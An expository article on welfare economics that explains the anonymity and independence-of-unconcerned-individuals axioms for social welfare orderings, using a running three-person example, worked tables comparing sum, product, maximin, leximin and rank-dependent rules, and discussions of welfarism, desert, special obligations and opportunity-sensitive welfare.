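# Anonymity and independence of unconcerned individuals as axioms for social welfare functions

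## Ranking lists of individual utilities

In welfare economics and ethics, a social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how well off each person is in them. The outcomes may be tax schedules, vaccination plans or whole futures of a country, but the rule uses only the list of individual utilities in each. Many such rules are possible, and economists and philosophers narrow them down with axioms, which are general conditions that an acceptable rule must meet. Anonymity requires that the ranking not depend on who has which utility. Independence of unconcerned individuals requires that people who are equally well off in two outcomes not affect how the two compare. Together with two further axioms, and when society has at least three people, these modest-looking conditions leave only rules that apply the same function to each person's utility and rank outcomes by the sum.

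The setting is a fixed group of n people. A utility vector u = (u1, ..., un) lists one number per person, and ui measures how well off person i is in the outcome. Take three people, A, B and C, and two outcomes:

P = (1, 9, c)
Q = (4, 4, c)

Moving from P to Q raises A's utility from 1 to 4 and lowers B's from 9 to 4. C's utility is c in both, so C is unconcerned whatever the value of c. For now, let c be 10.

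A social welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all such vectors. Completeness means that for any two vectors, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* presents both as the ordinary standards of rational individual choice, applied to a benevolent dictator who chooses for everyone.

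A welfare function W assigns a number to each vector. It represents an ordering if W(u) ≥ W(v) exactly when u is at least as good as v. Many functions can represent the same ordering. For example, multiplying the three utilities gives 90 for P and 160 for Q, and adding their natural logarithms gives about 4.50 and 5.08, but both functions rank all vectors with positive utilities the same way. Economists therefore usually interpret only the order of W's values, not their size, while philosophers are often comfortable treating social welfare as a real quantity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Some orderings, including one of the five rules below, cannot be represented by any welfare function.

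### Five rules and a disagreement

The utilitarian rule adds up the utilities. The product rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them and makes sense only when they are all positive. The minimum rule, or maximin, uses only the utility of the worst-off person. Leximin also starts with the worst-off, but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. A rank-dependent sum orders people from worst-off to best-off and adds their utilities weighted by position, here with weights 3, 2 and 1.

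| Rule | P = (1, 9, 10) | Q = (4, 4, 10) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 18 | P |
| Product | 90 | 160 | Q |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | Q |
| Leximin | 1, then 9, then 10 | 4, then 4, then 10 | Q |
| Rank-dependent sum | 3·1 + 2·9 + 1·10 = 31 | 3·4 + 2·4 + 1·10 = 30 | P |

In the last row, P still ranks higher, even though a unit of utility for the worst-off person counts three times as much as a unit for the best-off. A's gain of 3, at weight 3, adds 9 to the weighted total, while B's loss of 5, at weight 2, subtracts 10.

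Comparing P and Q will not settle which rule is right, because different rules can agree on a single case. Someone who is sure that Q is better could accept either the product rule or the minimum rule, but these disagree about (1, 9, 10) and (2, 2, 2). The product rule ranks the first list higher, since the products are 90 and 8, while the minimum rule ranks the second higher, since the minimums are 1 and 2. Axioms constrain a rule across all cases at once by excluding information. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described conditions of this kind as making specific types of information "inadmissible" in welfare judgements. Anonymity excludes people's names, and independence excludes the utility level of unconcerned people like C.

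### Strict Pareto and continuity

Two other conditions recur in nearly every theorem on the subject. The first is strict Pareto: if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is socially better. For example:

Under the strong Pareto axiom, the utility list (4, 4, 11) must rank above (4, 4, 10), because individual C is better off and nobody is worse off. The minimum rule compares only the lowest utility in each list, which is 4 in both, so it ranks the lists equally and violates the axiom.

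The other four rules satisfy the strict version, which Blackorby and Bossert (2004) call strong Pareto in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Maximin satisfies only a weaker version, under which society is better off whenever everyone gains.

Continuity is the requirement that arbitrarily small changes in utilities cannot reverse a strict social preference. In mathematical terms, for every vector v, the set of vectors at least as good as v and the set of vectors at most as good as v are both closed: each contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. Leximin fails:

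Leximin ranks (1, 9, 10) above (1, 2, 10) because the lowest utilities are equal and the second-lowest is 9 rather than 2. It ranks (1 + ε, 2, 10) above (1, 9, 10) for every positive ε, however small, because the lowest utility is then greater than 1.

So a tiny amount of utility for A outweighs 7 units for B, and the preference reverses as soon as that amount appears. The case for continuity is partly practical. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) introduces it to address the concern that slight measurement errors ought to have only a limited effect on the ranking. That concern is sensible statistically but less obviously an ethical argument, and someone who thinks the worst-off deserve absolute priority has no reason to give way to it.

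### Why only the utilities count

The discussion so far has assumed welfarism, the premise that two outcomes with the same utility vector are equally good, whatever else is true of them. Welfarism can be derived from three more basic conditions, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

Go back a step, to outcomes as full descriptions of the world. Suppose a method takes everyone's utilities over all outcomes and delivers a ranking of the outcomes themselves. Sen introduced methods of this type in 1970 under the name social welfare functional. The conditions are:

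- Unrestricted domain: the method delivers a ranking for every logically possible assignment of utilities to outcomes.
- Pareto indifference: if each person has the same utility in x as in y, then x and y are equally good.
- Binary independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on the utilities people have in x and in y, and not on their utilities in some third outcome.

If there are at least three outcomes and the domain is unrestricted, the other two conditions hold exactly when a single ordering of utility vectors generates every ranking the method produces. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit this result to Sen and to Peter Hammond.

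The proof is short when the outcomes are all distinct. Suppose that under one assignment of utilities x yields (1, 9, 10), y yields (4, 4, 10), and x ranks above y. Under a second assignment, two other outcomes, x′ and y′, yield the same two vectors. By unrestricted domain, the method also covers a third assignment, in which x and x′ both yield (1, 9, 10) while y and y′ both yield (4, 4, 10). There, x still ranks above y by binary independence. Pareto indifference makes x exactly as good as x′, and y exactly as good as y′, so x′ ranks above y′. By binary independence again, x′ also ranks above y′ under the second assignment. The ranking therefore depends only on the outcomes' utility vectors. If the two pairs overlap, d’Aspremont and Gevers reach the same conclusion by using an additional outcome.

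Of the three conditions, Pareto indifference has the most ethical content. Blackorby and Bossert defend it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that if one outcome is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise society may recommend empty gestures that help nobody and perhaps hurt some.

Binary independence has a more technical weakness, which Morreau and Weymark show with a two-person example. Alternative x yields utilities (40, 70) and y yields (50, 50), and society favours x for its larger sum. Everyone's well-being then halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). Somebody is now below a minimum acceptable level, so society switches to protecting the worst-off and favours y. If a statistician then halves the unit of measurement, the figures return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and binary independence requires society to favour x again, although nobody's life has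 improved. One cannot tell from the numbers alone whether well-being or the unit has changed. Morreau and Weymark therefore propose applying the conditions only within one fixed set of scales, where the single ordering of vectors still holds.

The main objection to welfarism is older and more fundamental. A utility vector doesn't record how people came to be where they are. Sen illustrated this with a parable, which d'Aspremont (1985) retells in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*. In the first version, a rich person has utility 10 and a poor person has 4, and a redistributive tax changes these to 8 and 7. In the second version, a cheerful, wealthy motorcyclist rides past a poor and sickly pedestrian, then falls into a ditch and is badly bruised. The pedestrian did nothing to cause the fall but is delighted by it. Their utilities also change from (10, 4) to (8, 7), so a welfarist who approves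 of the tax must also rank the accident above the uneventful ride. The sum, product and minimum of the utilities are all higher after the accident.

A list of utilities also omits whether people are responsible for how well off they are. One person may have a utility of 4 because of a disability and another because of a reckless bet, but both appear as 4 in the vector. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that stem from bad luck, want to separate circumstances such as social or racial background from matters such as effort, and they can't do this from utilities alone. Moulin considers the neglect of responsibility one of the two main objections to welfarism as a complete theory of justice.

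Ng (1990) replied to critics by confining welfarism to the assessment of consequences. This leaves room to condemn a person who pushes riders into ditches, but it doesn't help with the parable, where nobody pushed anyone and the question is which consequence is better. A more promising answer is to choose more carefully what the numbers measure. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, they need not be felt satisfactions. An ethical observer could use an index of primary goods (John Rawls's term for things like liberties and income that everyone is presumed to want) or of capabilities (Sen's term for what a person is able to do and be). An observer who refuses to credit the pedestrian's gloating writes 4 where Sen wrote 7, and then the accident is worse by strict Pareto alone. This approach leaves the mathematics unchanged, but much of the ethical argument has to take place before the ranking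 begins.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Voting rules also turn individual views into a social ranking, but they use much less information because they are based only on each person's order of preference, without utility numbers. In the choice between P and Q, A votes for Q, B votes for P and C is indifferent, so the result under majority voting is a tie. If B's utility in P fell from 9 to 4.01, the votes would stay the same, even though B would then lose almost nothing from a move to Q.

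Using so little information can be quite proper in an election, where officials often cannot elicit anything more from voters, but it works badly for judging distributions. d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. They compare only divisions that give the first person less than a third and split the rest evenly between the other two. Majority voting then ranks a division higher the less the first person gets. The Borda count, which scores each option by how many others each voter places below it, produces the same ranking.

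Rules for utility vectors avoid this result by comparing either people's utility levels or their utility differences. Comparing levels shows who is better off. For example, B in Q, at 4, is better off than A in P, at 1. Comparing differences shows who gains or loses more. In the move from P to Q, A gains 3 and B loses 5. Changing the utility scales shows which kind of comparison each rule depends on.

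Doubling all of A's numbers, as if A's utility were measured in units half the size, changes the vectors to (2, 9, 10) and (8, 4, 10). The sums become 21 and 22, so the utilitarian choice switches from P to Q. The sum is therefore meaningless unless people's units match. Adding 10 to all of A's numbers instead gives sums of 30 and 28, so P still wins. But that shift changes the vectors to (11, 9, 10) and (14, 4, 10), with minimums of 9 and 4, so the minimum rule's choice switches to P. The minimum rule requires comparable levels but not comparable differences. Replacing every number by its logarithm doesn't change its choice, whereas the sum of the logarithms favours Q. A rank-dependent sum requires both kinds of comparison, levels to sort people into positions and differences to trade one position against another. The product requires a meaningful zero. Doubling A's numbers doubles both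 products and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 10 to A's numbers changes the products from 90 and 160 to 990 and 560, which reverses the ranking.

Whether anyone can make such comparisons depends on what utility is. In small allocation problems it may be something tangible, such as Moulin's examples of the distance from a person's home to a public facility or the amount of a vitamin a person gets from a share of fruit. The taste for a piece of cake has no such common scale. If utility is pleasure, which only the person feeling it can observe, comparisons are hard to justify. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one could assign the same utility to everyone's best outcome, and likewise to everyone's worst. But then, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a modest eater content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone whom only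 caviar will satisfy, and it is not obvious that this is fair.

Another proposal was to count the just-noticeable steps between two options in each person's ranking. d'Aspremont quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's reply, in which one voter ranks a hundred candidates and so discerns 99 steps between the two who are standing. The other cares about a single issue, sorts the candidates into those for it and those against it, and discerns one step. The first voter gets their way, but this does not show that they care more.

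One response to these difficulties is to give up comparisons between people and treat each person's utility scale as arbitrary and unrelated to anyone else's. Blackorby and Bossert explain that the only continuous orderings that then register an improvement when everybody gains are dictatorships, in which one named person's utility decides everything. The result is the same if each person's utility is measured more finely but still separately, because a comparison of two vectors uses only two numbers for each person, and a suitable change of unit and origin can turn those into any other two in the same order.

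An example shows why equal treatment in particular becomes impossible. Suppose that swapping two people's utilities never matters, so that (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good. Since the scales are arbitrary, we can relabel the first person's levels 1 and 2 as 1 and 4, and the second person's levels 1 and 2 as 2 and 3. The vectors become (1, 3) and (4, 2), which must still be equally good. Swapping the utilities in (4, 2) gives (2, 4), so (1, 3) and (2, 4) must also be equally good, although both people are better off in (2, 4).

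## Anonymity: names do not matter

From here on, a 9 for A and a 9 for B mean that their lives are equally good. When utilities are not comparable, *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) calls the usual anonymity axiom too strong and proposes a weaker one as the requirement of impartiality.

The usual axiom is about permutations. A permutation σ of the n people reassigns the entries of a utility vector so that each entry goes to exactly one person. A social welfare ordering is anonymous if, for every vector u and every permutation σ,

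(u1, ..., un) and (uσ(1), ..., uσ(n)) are equally good.

The numbers in P = (1, 9, 10) have six arrangements, and an anonymous ordering ranks all six equally. To test whether an ordering is anonymous, we only need to check swaps between two people, because every permutation of a finite set of people is a sequence of such swaps. For example, (1, 9, 10) becomes (9, 1, 10) when A and B swap, and then (9, 10, 1) when B and C swap. If each swap leaves welfare unchanged, so does the whole sequence, by transitivity.

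d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state the axiom one level up, for Sen's social welfare functionals. If A and B exchange their entire utility functions, so that A now has in every outcome what B used to have and vice versa, the ranking of outcomes must stay the same. This sounds weaker, and majority voting passes it without comparing anyone's utility with anyone else's. But under welfarism it leads to the version above. Suppose x gives A and B the utilities (1, 9), y gives them (9, 1), and x ranks above y. After the exchange x gives (9, 1) and y gives (1, 9), and x must still rank above y. So (1, 9) beats (9, 1) and (9, 1) beats (1, 9), which is impossible. The two must be equally good.

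### What the axiom excludes and what it lets through

Dictatorship violates anonymity. If A's utility alone determines the ranking, (9, 1, 10) ranks above (1, 9, 10), even though the two differ only in who gets which utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that only the dictator's name accounts for his privilege.

Giving people unequal weights also violates anonymity. Suppes (1966), in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, imagines an administrator who divides a commodity among three people and weights their shares by 2, 1/3 and 1/3. The division (4, 1, 1) then scores 8⅔ and (1, 2, 4) scores 4, although the second has the larger unweighted total. Swapping the first and third people's shares in (4, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 4) and cuts the score to 3⅔. A rule also violates anonymity if it counts members of a high caste twice, or uses everyone else's utilities only to break ties. An anonymous rule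 can still rank a caste society highly if the utilities in it are good enough, but who is on top can't affect the ranking.

In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a weaker symmetry condition, under which any two people must have at least one conflict of interest that society regards as a tie. This rules out dictators but still allows some people to count more than others. For example, if A counts twice as much as B, a gain of 1 for A exactly offsets a loss of 2 for B.

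Anonymity permits many rules that most people would find objectionable. The sum of the squares of everyone's utility, with utilities of zero or more, is anonymous and satisfies strict Pareto, but it gives (5, 5, 5) a score of 75 and (0, 0, 15) a score of 225. Leximax, the mirror image of leximin, is also anonymous. It compares the best-off positions first and looks further down only to break ties. Anonymity therefore allows a dictatorship by whoever holds a given rank, though not by a named person. d'Aspremont and Gevers found that their other conditions admitted both leximin and leximax, and had to add an axiom that only excludes leximax.

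### Equality, transfers and neutrality

Treating people equally in the evaluation is therefore different from preferring that they have equal utilities. Economists usually express the second idea with the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person does not lower welfare if the total stays fixed and the gap between them shrinks. Moving 2 units from B to A turns (1, 9, 10) into (3, 7, 10), which must then be at least as good. Anonymity does not determine how these two lists compare, because neither is a rearrangement of the other. For example, the sum of squared utilities satisfies anonymity but violates Pigou-Dalton, since this transfer lowers it from 182 to 158.

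A rule can also favour transfers that reduce inequality and still violate anonymity. In a society of two people, A and B, a rule could add their utilities, then subtract a tenth of the gap if A is ahead and a fifth if B is ahead. Any transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it raises the score, but with A's utility listed first, (9, 1) scores 9.2 and (1, 9) only 8.4.

The words "without reversing it", which d'Aspremont and Gevers include in their statement of the principle, matter because without them the principle, together with continuity, would imply anonymity. A transfer of slightly less than 8 turns (1, 9) into almost (9, 1), with a slightly smaller gap. In the limit, (9, 1) would have to be at least as good as (1, 9), and the same argument works in the other direction.

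Neutrality is the requirement that the labels on outcomes don't matter, while anonymity is the same requirement for the labels on people. Dictatorship is neutral but not anonymous. A rule that a constitution can be changed only with two-thirds of the votes is anonymous, because every vote counts the same, but it isn't neutral, because the status quo has an advantage. Welfarism already guarantees neutrality, because it ranks outcomes only by their utility vectors.

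### Anonymity joined to strict Pareto

Anonymity alone lets us compare only rearrangements of the same numbers. Adding strict Pareto lets us compare many more cases, including some in which people's interests conflict.

Let c be 5 and compare (1, 9, 5) with (9, 2, 5). Strict Pareto alone can't rank them, because A gains and B drops from 9 to 2. But anonymity makes (1, 9, 5) as good as (9, 1, 5), and strict Pareto makes (9, 2, 5) better than (9, 1, 5), since B has 2 instead of 1 and the others have the same. So (9, 2, 5) is better than (1, 9, 5).

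Sorting both lists gives the answer more quickly:

| Position | (1, 9, 5) | (9, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 |
| Best-off | 9 | 9 |

In general, u is better than v if u's sorted list is at least as high as v's at every position and higher at one or more. Economists call this the Suppes-Sen grading principle. Suppes used "grading principle" for any ranking that is transitive and never places each of two things above the other, but may leave some pairs unranked. His first example from welfare economics was the principle this report calls strict Pareto. He remarked that "any administrator who did not satisfy it would be stoned out of office", and he considered it very weak.

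Comparing sorted lists gives the same result as trying every rearrangement. If some rearrangement of v gives nobody more than they have in u, then for each k, the k people with the lowest utilities in u each have, in the rearranged v, no more than the k-th lowest level of u. So the k-th lowest level of v can't be higher than that of u. Conversely, if this holds for every k, we get the required rearrangement by giving the k-th lowest level of v to the person with the k-th lowest level in u.

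The principle does not rank P and Q in the running example. With c = 5, P sorts to (1, 5, 9) and Q to (4, 4, 5), so Q is higher at the lowest position and P is higher at the other two. The pair is unranked whatever C's utility is. The size of the differences does not matter either. The lists (1, 2, 2) and (0.99, 100, 100) are unranked because the first is higher by 0.01 at the lowest position.

No further reasoning from these two axioms alone can fill the gaps. Suppose u is higher than v at one position and lower at another. A rank-dependent sum with nearly all its weight on the first position prefers u, and one with nearly all its weight on the second prefers v. As long as every position keeps some positive weight, both sums satisfy anonymity and strict Pareto. The Suppes-Sen principle is therefore exactly the part on which all orderings that satisfy the two axioms agree. (With infinitely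 many people, the axioms can contradict each other.)

Like the minimum rule, this common ground requires comparisons of utility levels but not of differences.

### The argument from impartiality

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999) classes anonymity as an ethical axiom rather than an assumption about measurement, and takes it to express impartiality in social evaluation. This reading is natural, but it doesn't yet explain why an impartial judge must regard two lists as equally good when one is a rearrangement of the other.

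Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, explains anonymity in terms of claims. A person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and no claim if they are equally well off in both. Between (1, 9, c) and (9, 1, c), C has no claim, A has a claim in favour of the second outcome, and B has a claim in favour of the first. Each claim is for a gain from 1 to 9, so the two are equally strong and the outcomes are equally just. As before, chaining swaps extends the result to longer permutations.

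The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on Adler's assumption, at this stage, that people do not differ in any respect other than well-being that could make one person's claim stronger than another's. The interesting objections to anonymity all deny this assumption.

### Desert

Adler quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson in which two people, Smith and Jones, are equally badly off. Smith has lived prudently and suffered an accident through no fault of his own. Jones was born to every advantage and has mismanaged his life. A planner can raise either man's welfare by one unit. If both start at 1, the choice is between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Anonymity implies that these outcomes are equally good, but many people would help Smith.

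Someone might defend giving person 1 double weight on the ground that person 1 is hardworking in every outcome. The usual anonymity axiom permutes people's utilities but not how hardworking they are, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) concede in *Multi-Profile Welfarism* that this makes the axiom less attractive.

In the paper's version of anonymity, each person has a utility function and a function that describes their other characteristics in each outcome, such as whether they work hard. If people exchange both functions, the ranking of outcomes must stay the same. A rule that gives double weight to whoever works hard satisfies this version, because the extra weight goes to whoever receives that characteristic in the exchange, but a rule that always gives double weight to person 1 violates it. This version excludes only the claim that identity by itself justifies special treatment,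 and it is hard to see who would defend that claim.

But Blackorby and colleagues prove that this milder axiom, combined with the three conditions behind welfarism, implies ordinary anonymity. Suppose Smith is listed first and Jones second, and (2, 1) ranks above (1, 2) because Smith is the prudent one. Under welfarism, the ranking of two utility vectors doesn't depend on people's other characteristics, so (2, 1) must also rank above (1, 2) when Jones is the prudent one. Now let the two men exchange both utilities and characters. The milder axiom requires that the outcome that benefits the prudent man still rank higher, but he is now second on the list, so (1, 2) must rank above (2, 1). To avoid this contradiction, the two vectors must be ranked equally.

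So the reply shows that anonymity does not by definition rule out considering merit, but it doesn't justify giving Smith his extra unit. Pareto indifference and binary independence together exclude merit, so anyone who wants to help Smith first has to give up one of these conditions or restrict the cases they cover. Blackorby and colleagues don't think helping him is worth that.

Adler shows that weighting well-being by desert can favor an outcome in which everyone is worse off. In one example, an outcome's score is the sum of each person's desert times the square root of their well-being. If Sofia has well-being 100 and desert 2, and Gabriel has well-being 25 and desert 3, the total is 20 + 15 = 35. If Sofia instead has well-being 98 and desert 3, and Gabriel has well-being 24 and desert 2, the total rises to about 29.7 + 9.8 = 39.5.

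The trouble arises because what Sofia and Gabriel each deserve varies with the outcome. When each person's desert is the same in every outcome, Adler finds that desert weights are consistent with the Pareto principles. That covers Smith and Jones, whose pasts are settled before the planner chooses. A defender of desert could therefore adopt a rule that applies desert weights only when the policy does not affect what people deserve. Adler rejects this restriction as absurd, since a policy might well make people more or less prudent. He may be right about a complete theory of justice, but the restricted rule would still cover many ordinary decisions about aid.

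Another way out, building desert into the index so that it measures a mixture of welfare and merit, backfires. If merit raises the index, Smith already counts as better off than Jones, so any rule that favours the worse-off will help Jones first. If merit lowers the index, making people less deserving counts as an improvement.

### Special obligations

A parent who can save either their own child or a stranger's child will save their own, and most people think that is right. Anonymity seems to imply that the parent should be indifferent.

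Anonymity implies only that the two outcomes are equally good from a standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular, which d'Aspremont and Gevers describe as that of an ethical observer. They see nothing inconsistent in approving of a voting procedure while morally objecting to a law it produces. In the same way, the parent can accept that the outcomes are equally good and still have a duty to one child, because a social welfare ordering ranks outcomes for everyone at once rather than prescribing what a particular person should do.

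This defence is weaker for governments, which are supposed to act on social evaluations and also claim special duties to their own citizens. A finance ministry that applies anonymity only to citizens will look impartial, but its rule in effect gives foreigners a weight of zero. Blackorby and colleagues note that one society's decisions affect people elsewhere and people not yet born, and that theorists therefore usually extend such principles to whole histories of the world. Once all these people are included, a preference for citizens is a personal weight like any other, and a government that wants to keep it has to defend it as a duty, as the parent does.

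### Historical disadvantage and social types

Past injustice often lowers the present utilities of the people it harmed. An anonymous rule can then give them priority simply because they are worse off. It is harder to decide whether their history should count even when the utilities are the same.

In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) apply anonymity to social types, which are groups of people who share circumstances beyond their control, such as parental income. Each type has its own income distribution, which represents the prospects of someone born into it. Under their anonymity axiom, permuting these distributions among the types leaves social welfare unchanged. They begin with types of equal size; unequal sizes require further axioms.

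Anonymity among types does not imply anonymity among individual incomes. Suppose two people have rich parents and two have poor parents, and that two of the four earn $2 while the others earn $1. If both high earners have rich parents, opportunities are very unequal. If each type has one high earner and one low earner, the two types have identical prospects. The two societies differ only in who receives which income, so ordinary anonymity applied to incomes would rank them equally. A planner averse to unequal opportunity prefers the second. Anonymity among types, like anonymity among individuals, is not a preference for equality. The planner's aversion comes from a separate axiom, under which giving two types the average of their distributions is never worse.

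Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (*In Defense of Welfarism*, 2002) argue against the general move from well-being to opportunities. They point out that although parents typically try to provide opportunities for their children, opportunities are not necessarily what the parents care about.

Even among types, Wienand and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymity axiom excludes a plausible egalitarian preference. Suppose that in one society everyone with rich parents earns $1 and everyone with poor parents earns $2, while in another the incomes are reversed. Anonymity makes the two equally good, but an egalitarian might prefer the first because rich and poor families trade places from one generation to the next. Wienand and colleagues reply that they evaluate the opportunities of individuals, not the fortunes of dynasties, so a type's label has no moral weight beyond the opportunities attached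 to it.

Adding the parents to the list does not recover the egalitarian's preference. Suppose a rich parent had $2 and a poor parent $1, with one child each. If the families trade places, the incomes are 2 and 1 for the rich parent and child, and 1 and 2 for the poor parent and child. If they don't, the incomes are 2 and 2, then 1 and 1. Both lists contain two 1s and two 2s, so anonymity among individuals still gives a tie. Only the family totals differ, at 3 and 3 in the first case and 4 and 2 in the second. Someone who prefers the first case must therefore count families instead of people, or appeal to how the rich family got its money, which isn't included in any list of incomes or utilities.

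## Independence of unconcerned individuals

An anonymous rule does not depend on who has which utility, but its ranking of two alternatives may still depend on the utility of people whom the choice does not affect. Independence of unconcerned individuals rules out this dependence. For example, the third person, C, has utility c in both P = (1, 9, c) and Q = (4, 4, c), so the ranking of P and Q must be the same whatever c is.

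Moulin states the condition for one person at a time. Write u[j = a] for the vector u with person j's entry replaced by the number a. A social welfare ordering is independent of unconcerned individuals if, for all vectors u and v, every person j and all numbers a and b,

u[j = a] is at least as good as v[j = a] exactly when u[j = b] is at least as good as v[j = b].

Each half of the condition compares two outcomes in which j is equally well off, and the halves differ only in j's level. So if P ranks above Q when C has 10 in both, P must also rank above Q when C has 0 in both. If P and Q are tied in the first case, they must also be tied in the second.

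This does not make C count for less than other people. If C had 10 in P and 12 in Q, C would be concerned, and a rule could give C's gain as much weight as anyone's. C can also be unconcerned while having a demanding job in one outcome and early retirement in the other, as long as the two lives are equally good.

The one-person condition extends to groups. Suppose a fourth person, D, has utility 3 in both outcomes, and we want to move C from 10 to 0 and D from 3 to 7. We can change them one at a time:

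- (1, 9, 10, 3) against (4, 4, 10, 3)
- (1, 9, 0, 3) against (4, 4, 0, 3)
- (1, 9, 0, 7) against (4, 4, 0, 7)

Only C's level changes between the first pair and the second, and only D's between the second and the third. By Moulin's condition, all three pairs therefore have the same ranking. We can use the second pair even if it never occurs in practice, because a social welfare ordering ranks all vectors. The same argument works for any finite number of people. Blackorby and colleagues state the group version directly, requiring that when a change affects only one group's utilities, the ranking depend only on those utilities.

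With anonymity, it is enough to check independence for one person. Suppose that whenever C has the same level in both vectors, changing that level doesn't affect their ranking, and that A is unconcerned in some other comparison. Swapping A's and C's levels in both vectors makes C the unconcerned person, so the shared level can be changed without affecting the ranking. The levels can then be swapped back. Neither swap changes welfare, so changing A's level doesn't affect the ranking either.

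### Moving C from 10 to 0

The five rules from the first section give these results:

| Rule | P and Q with c = 0 | Better outcome | P and Q with c = 10 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 and 8 | P | 20 and 18 | P |
| Product | 0 and 0 | tie | 90 and 160 | Q |
| Minimum | 0 and 0 | tie | 1 and 4 | Q |
| Leximin | 0, 1, 9 and 0, 4, 4 | Q | 1, 9, 10 and 4, 4, 10 | Q |
| Rank-dependent sum | 11 and 12 | Q | 31 and 30 | P |

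The sum satisfies independence because c adds the same amount to both totals. The product multiplies both scores by c, which leaves their order unchanged as long as c is positive. At c = 0.01, for example, the scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so Q is still better. At c = 0, both scores are zero and the alternatives tie. This is a reason to restrict the product rule to positive utilities, where it satisfies independence.

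Leximin also satisfies the axiom. Without C, the sorted lists are (1, 9) and (4, 4), and leximin ranks Q higher because 4 is greater than 1 in the first position. If c is 1 or less, it takes the first position in both lists, and the comparison of 4 with 1 moves to the second. If c is 4 or more, that comparison stays in the first position and still decides the ranking. If c is between 1 and 4, for example 2, the lists become (1, 2, 9) and (2, 4, 4), and Q still ranks higher because 2 is greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to longer lists.

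The minimum rule violates independence of unconcerned individuals. When C's utility c is 0 in both outcomes, C is the worst-off person in both, so the rule ranks the two outcomes as tied whatever the others' utilities are. Changing the common value of c can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it can't reverse one.

The rank-dependent sum does reverse its ranking of P and Q as c changes. With c = 0, C is at the bottom, so A and B have weights 2 and 1. Moving from P to Q then adds 2·3 = 6 for A's gain and subtracts 1·5 = 5 for B's loss. With c = 10, C is at the top, so A and B have weights 3 and 2, and B's loss outweighs A's gain. The ranking changes at c = 8, where both outcomes score 28. A planner using this rule who knew everything about A and B would still have to find out whether c is above or below 8.

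C's level matters because it affects A's and B's positions. Once C is at the top in both outcomes, raising C's level further does not change the ranking of the outcomes. At c = 100, P still scores higher, by 121 to 120. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers define a weaker separability axiom that applies only to vectors whose entries are in order of size. The rank-dependent sum satisfies this axiom.

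### Neither axiom implies the other

The rank-dependent sum is anonymous but violates independence. The weighted sum 2uA + uB + uC satisfies independence. It scores P at 11 + c and Q at 12 + c, so Q is better by 1 whatever the value of c, and c cancels in the same way in every other comparison where C is unconcerned. The rule violates anonymity because A counts double. Both rules are continuous and satisfy strict Pareto, so neither axiom implies the other, even given these two conditions.

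In a society of two people, strict Pareto already implies independence. Suppose person B is unconcerned, so the comparison is between the utility vectors (x, b) and (y, b), where x and y are person A's utilities. Strict Pareto ranks the outcome with the higher utility for A first, and if x = y the two vectors are identical. The ranking is therefore the same for every b. The same argument applies if A is the unconcerned person.

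A rank-dependent sum with weights 2 and 1 therefore satisfies independence in a two-person society. Violations can arise only when there are at least three people. Even in a large society, strict Pareto settles every comparison in which all the concerned people are on the same side. Independence adds a requirement only for conflicts, such as the one between A and B, in which somebody else neither gains nor loses. This is why the theorem in the next section, which derives an additive welfare function, assumes at least three people.

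### The history of the condition and its variants

The idea predates its current names. Blackorby and colleagues trace versions of the additive theorem to the economists Marcus Fleming, who started from a set of ethical postulates in his article *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (Fleming, 1952), and Gérard Debreu, whose 1960 work on utility theory included a condition called strong separability.

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers introduced "separability with respect to unconcerned individuals", taking the word "unconcerned" from Sen. Their brief defence was that letting the welfare level of such people influence collective choice would seem unreasonable. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), Maskin called the condition "elimination of indifferent individuals" and described it as essentially Debreu's. Philosophers and economists now often call it just "separability".

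These versions differ slightly. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, points out that the 1977 axiom covers only people who are indifferent between all the available outcomes, whereas C may be indifferent between P and Q but care a great deal about some third outcome. Under welfarism the difference disappears, because the ranking of (1, 9, 10) and (4, 4, 10) is the same in every situation that produces these two vectors, including one in which C has 10 in every outcome. The 1977 axiom applies to that situation, so changing C's 10 to 0 there does not affect the ranking.

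A more important difference is that Moulin's condition allows us to change C's utility but not to delete C. Fleurbaey also describes a stronger version, common in the theory of fair allocation, in which we may remove unconcerned people from the population. A rule that adds utilities in societies of three and multiplies them in societies of two satisfies Moulin's condition but not the stronger one. With C present, P beats Q by 10 + c to 8 + c, whatever C's utility c is. If we delete C, Q wins by 16 to 9.

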